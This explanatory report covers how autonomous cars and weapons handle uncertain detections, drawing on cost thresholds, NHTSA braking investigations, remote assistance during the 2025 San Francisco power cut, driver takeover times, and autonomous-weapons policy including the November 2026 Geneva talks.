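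The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the latest update to January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered another update by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the details below come from the 2023 version.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt, and most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials. Some operator-supervised defences that protect staffed bases or vehicles from sudden or massed attacks are exempt from that approval. The exemption probably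 covers systems like Patriot, even though Patriot was involved in two of the best-documented failures of automated targeting.

The realistic-testing rule addresses known weaknesses better than unknown ones. In a June letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would prevent adversaries from manipulating weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian harm, and what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host US forces. The directive's terms are also in dispute, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating its definitions without replacing them.

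The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons in almost the same way but wants binding international law. It would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. In its 2021 position, it recommended limiting the types of target, the area and duration of an attack, and the situations in which forces use such weapons, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians.

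An "unpredictable" weapon could mean any weapon that might fail in an unforeseen way, which would include every weapon with learned perception. The Red Cross applies the term to weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A commander might keep a weapon outside that definition without foreseeing each error, by using it only in a small area and for a short time, so that even a bad error could do only limited harm.

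### What Geneva decided in November 2026

On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They did not agree to the mandate the Red Cross wanted, which was to negotiate a binding treaty. A group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

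The convention dates from 1980, has 128 member states and already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters, that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough.

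Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross said countries had missed an opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. The talks had gone on for more than a decade without a mandate to develop any instrument, but the new mandate adds no restrictions until at least 2028.

A treaty would also be hard to enforce. As Hindustan Times points out, a drone that attacks a target chosen by an operator can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that chooses its own. Inspectors could tell them apart only from the software and records of what the operator did. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the software because it was unencrypted.

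## What a system can do when it is unsure

A car or a weapon will sometimes detect something it cannot identify. Its developers have to decide in advance what it should do then. The right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would cause and how much time is left to act.

### When should a car brake?

Let *p* be the probability that an obstacle is really there. Braking is the better choice if

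*p* × cost of a collision > (1 − *p*) × cost of needless braking

If a collision is *R* times as costly as needless braking, this becomes

*p* > 1 / (*R* + 1)

With *R* = 1,000, the car should brake whenever the probability exceeds about 0.1%. This assumes that braking prevents the collision. If braking only halves the harm, the threshold doubles to about 0.2%.

A car that follows this rule will often brake for false alarms. In the earlier calculation for unknown objects, about one in 5,300 alarms from a single detector was real, which is below the threshold for braking. Requiring a camera and a lidar detector to agree raised this to about one in 280, which is above the threshold. But at ten frames a second, the two detectors would agree on a false alarm every 40 seconds on average, and the car would brake hard each time.

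Nobody would ride in such a car, so the assumed harm from needless braking must be too low. It leaves out, for example, the risk of being hit from behind. If one in every 200 sudden stops caused a rear-end crash as bad as hitting the obstacle, the threshold would rise to about 0.6%. The car would then ignore the alarms that are real one time in 280, and would occasionally hit a real obstacle.

The rule also needs a more precise probability than the software can usually supply. By the rule of three, engineers would need 3,000 alarms of one type, all of them false, to show that such alarms are real less than 0.1% of the time. An unusual type of alarm won't provide that many examples.

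### How often cars brake for nothing

The best public evidence on false braking comes from driver-assistance systems. The US regulator NHTSA spent more than four years investigating Tesla cars that slowed suddenly while using cruise control or Tesla's more automated driving features. It closed the case in June 2026 with about 25,900 reports for 695,000 cars, or one for every 27 cars (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026). The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

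Some of Tesla's data matched its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and reports later fell to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Publicity affects how many people complain, so these counts are not failure rates. They also don't show whether the changes made the cars miss more real obstacles.

False braking has had worse results in heavy trucks. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Daimler trucks and 347 reports that may relate to the fault, including 24 with a crash and one with a death. Daimler said the truck braked only briefly and lost about 5 mph in the vast majority of cases. The same models had far fewer claims with another supplier's braking system, so the system's design seems to matter as well as the traffic. A similar investigation of Honda cars had 475 reports and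 three crashes, according to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem*. People are more likely to report a crash than a harmless jolt, so the share of false braking that ends in a crash is probably lower than these counts suggest.

All these vehicles had a driver who could press the accelerator. A driverless car has to correct its own mistake.

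### Slowing down to get a better look

A car doesn't have to choose between braking hard and driving on. If it travels at speed *v*, reacts after a delay *t* and brakes at a rate *a*, it needs this distance to stop:

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

A vehicle travelling at 29 m/s (65 mph) takes about 113 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s² after a one-second delay. It covers 29 m during the delay and 84 m while braking. At 20 m/s (45 mph), with the same delay and braking, it takes 60 m.

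Suppose the car detects an unclear shape 150 m ahead. If it keeps its speed, it has 1.3 seconds before it reaches the last point from which it can stop in time. If it immediately brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it has 2.7 seconds. It will also be 80 m from the object at that point instead of 113 m, so the object will look about 40% larger to the camera and more laser beams will hit it.

Slowing gently does little harm, so it makes sense at a much lower probability than hard braking does. If it does a hundredth as much harm and still gives the car enough time to avoid the collision, the threshold falls from 0.1% to about 0.001%. A car should therefore slow down for many uncertain detections and brake hard for few of them. But slowing only postpones the decision about whether to stop. The Waymo car in San Antonio slowed for floodwater and then drove into it.

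### Asking a person far away

Once a car has slowed or stopped, it can send a question to a remote assistant. At most companies the assistant gives information or suggests a path, and the car's software does the driving. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help, so outsiders cannot judge how much the vehicles depend on remote help.

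Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that a truck should stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote to Markey that an answer takes seconds on average, and that its cars settle the vast majority of their questions before the assistant responds. It also wrote that remote help isn't meant for avoiding collisions in real time. A five-second wait would be too long for that, because a car at 29 m/s travels 145 m in that time, which is further than it needs to stop.

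The companies also say that their vehicles can reject unsafe advice. This protection is limited because a car requests advice when it is unsure, and the more unsure it is, the less able it is to recognize a wrong answer. According to the NTSB, a Waymo in Austin that requested advice about a school bus did not reject the wrong answer it received.

### The San Francisco power cut

A company can manage with few assistants because cars rarely need them at the same moment. As of February 2026, Waymo had about 70 on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

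On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car would sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it could go, and wait for the reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service and had not yet adjusted them to the size of its fleet.

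Traffic lights began failing around noon. Waymo (2026) wrote in a filing to California's utilities regulator that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and replies slowed, so some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Such a queue can form quickly. If 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per question, they can answer 40 questions a minute. If 800 cars each ask once an hour, about 13 questions arrive each minute, and the number will practically never reach 40 if the cars ask independently. But if dark traffic signals make each car ask after every five minutes of driving, the cars would ask 160 questions a minute if nobody had to wait. The assistants can still answer only 40, so each car gets one answer every 20 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and waits for the other 15,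 and together the waiting cars block the streets even though each is following a cautious rule.

Waymo counted 829 cars that were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo noted that some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams, so the count does not measure how many cars froze at dark signals.

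In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city reports 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and were on the phone for more than two and a half hours, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. The city couldn't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and it thinks its records miss many incidents because staff had more urgent work.

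Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". He seems right about how the software handled dark traffic signals, since the cars crossed thousands of them, but the software also determined when to ask for help and where to wait. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that pausing in a live traffic lane shouldn't count as reaching a safe state. He has spent years urging the engineers who define levels of driving automation to set a minimum standard for where a car may stop. He also noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking each other, so helping them one at a time, in the order they asked, may not have cleared the jam.

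Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of them. These changes should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake might cause every car in the city to send requests about other hazards at once, such as rubble or crowds in the road. The city therefore wants regulators to require emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and takes cars out of service if necessary. That would work for any kind of surge, as long as the cars can get off the road in time.

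### Staying away from trouble

A company can also avoid situations where the system may be unsure by narrowing its operating conditions, as Waymo did with its limits on freeways and bad weather. This works even if the software doesn't improve, but someone has to recognise the danger early enough. On 4 April 2026, 16 days before the flood that led to Waymo's recall, people had to pull another empty Waymo out of high water in San Antonio, according to WPXI (2026). A limit imposed after that incident might have prevented the later one.

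Restricting the conditions in which cars operate also takes time to work when they are already on the road. San Francisco received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because the cars still had to cross the same dark intersections to park or return to their depots.

### Handing control to someone on board

Some cars drive themselves only in certain conditions and ask a person on board to take over when those conditions end. That person may be watching a film. Researchers measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate action, which they usually define as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

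Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across the studies pooled in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). Averages in real cars from four manufacturers were shorter, between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, but those drivers were probably testers who were already watching the road.

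At 29 m/s, a car travels 79 m during a 2.72-second delay before braking and another 84 m while braking, so it needs 163 m to stop. With a one-second delay, it would need 113 m. The 163 m estimate may still be too optimistic, because a driver can press the brake before understanding what is happening.

The average also hides the slowest drivers. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times have a long tail of people who need far more than the average. They define a takeover buffer:

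buffer = time the car allows − time the driver needs

A negative buffer means the driver is still working out the situation when the car gives up control. If a system allows ten seconds and 1% of drivers need longer, 100 out of every 10,000 handovers will end that way. Allowing much more time doesn't fully solve the problem, because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

A car travelling at 29 m/s covers 290 m in ten seconds. At that distance, rows of laser beams spaced 0.2 degrees apart are about a metre from each other, so only one or two rows might hit a kangaroo. A car can give ten seconds' warning of a limit it knows about, such as the end of its approved road, but rarely of an animal.

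Drivers take over faster when the request includes a sound or vibration, when they aren't holding a device, and when they have already taken over once during the experiment. That last result is a problem for rare events, because drivers get less practice at taking over as cars improve.

### Which default is safe?

The braking rule works for other decisions under doubt. A system should act only if the probability that the object is what it seems to be exceeds

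cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of holding back wrongly)

The table applies this to four cases. The costs are invented, and for air defence they are numbers of deaths.

| Decision | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of holding back wrongly | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car brakes for a possible animal | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| A drone attacks a possible military vehicle | 20 | 1 | 95% |
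| An air-defence crew fires at a missile that may be a friendly two-seat jet | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| The same crew fires at a missile that may be an airliner | 200 | 20 | 91% |

A car should act on slight evidence, while a drone should attack only if it is nearly certain. Decisions about weapons also have to follow the law, which doesn't let an attacker simply trade civilian lives against the value of a target.

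A taxi on a city street can usually stop, because traffic is slow and drivers expect stops. The San Francisco evening shows that stopping is a safe default for one car but not for hundreds, since each additional stopped car makes it harder for an ambulance to get through.

On a freeway, stopping in the lane is dangerous even for one car. A driver who comes round a bend at 29 m/s (65 mph) and first sees the stopped car 100 m ahead would hit it at about 26 mph, assuming the same delay and braking as before. The car should leave the lane before stopping, but it has to find a clear shoulder with the same sensors and software that are in doubt. Waymo has a tool that lets a remote assistant prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Tesla lets its remote operators drive a car directly as a last resort, at no more than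 10 mph.

If the target is uncertain, an attacking drone can usually abort. Its side loses an opportunity but often gets another. The drone still has to come down somewhere, and the location matters if it carries explosives. Opponents can also make targets look doubtful to trigger an abort.

Air defence has no safe default, because holding fire may let a missile through and firing may kill friendly airmen, as happened with the Patriot units in 2003. In the table, the same crew should fire at a 9% chance that the track is hostile in one case and wait for a 91% chance in the other. The crew therefore needs to know not only what the radar track looks like but also what else is flying nearby, which better recognition software alone can't provide.

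### When the link to a person fails

A person can approve a decision only if the question reaches them and the answer gets back in time. If a Waymo car loses its connection, it is supposed to keep driving until it finds somewhere suitable to pull over. The San Francisco power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In its account, Waymo blames the delays on the number of requests and doesn't mention lost connections, so it is unclear whether lost connections contributed.

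When a weapon loses contact with its operator, there must be a rule for whether human approval given earlier still holds. The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons covered this for uncrewed systems that attack only targets a person has selected. If such a system lost communications, it could not select new targets itself, but the directive did not stop it from attacking a target an operator had already selected. The department replaced that edition in 2023.

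If an operator approves a strike before the communications link fails, that approval becomes less reliable with time because civilians may arrive at the target. The system can therefore reasonably rely on it for much longer in an empty desert than in a busy town.

If a weapon aborts whenever it loses contact, an opponent can defeat it by jamming its radio. That gives armies a strong reason to let software finish an attack alone, as last-mile autonomy does after an operator has chosen the target. Letting the software choose the target as well makes the weapon even harder to jam, but removes the operator's chance to reject a wrong target.

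Air defence depends less on a radio link, because the operator can sit beside the launcher. Jamming can still cut the crew off from headquarters and other radars, so they must decide with less information about which aircraft are friendly.
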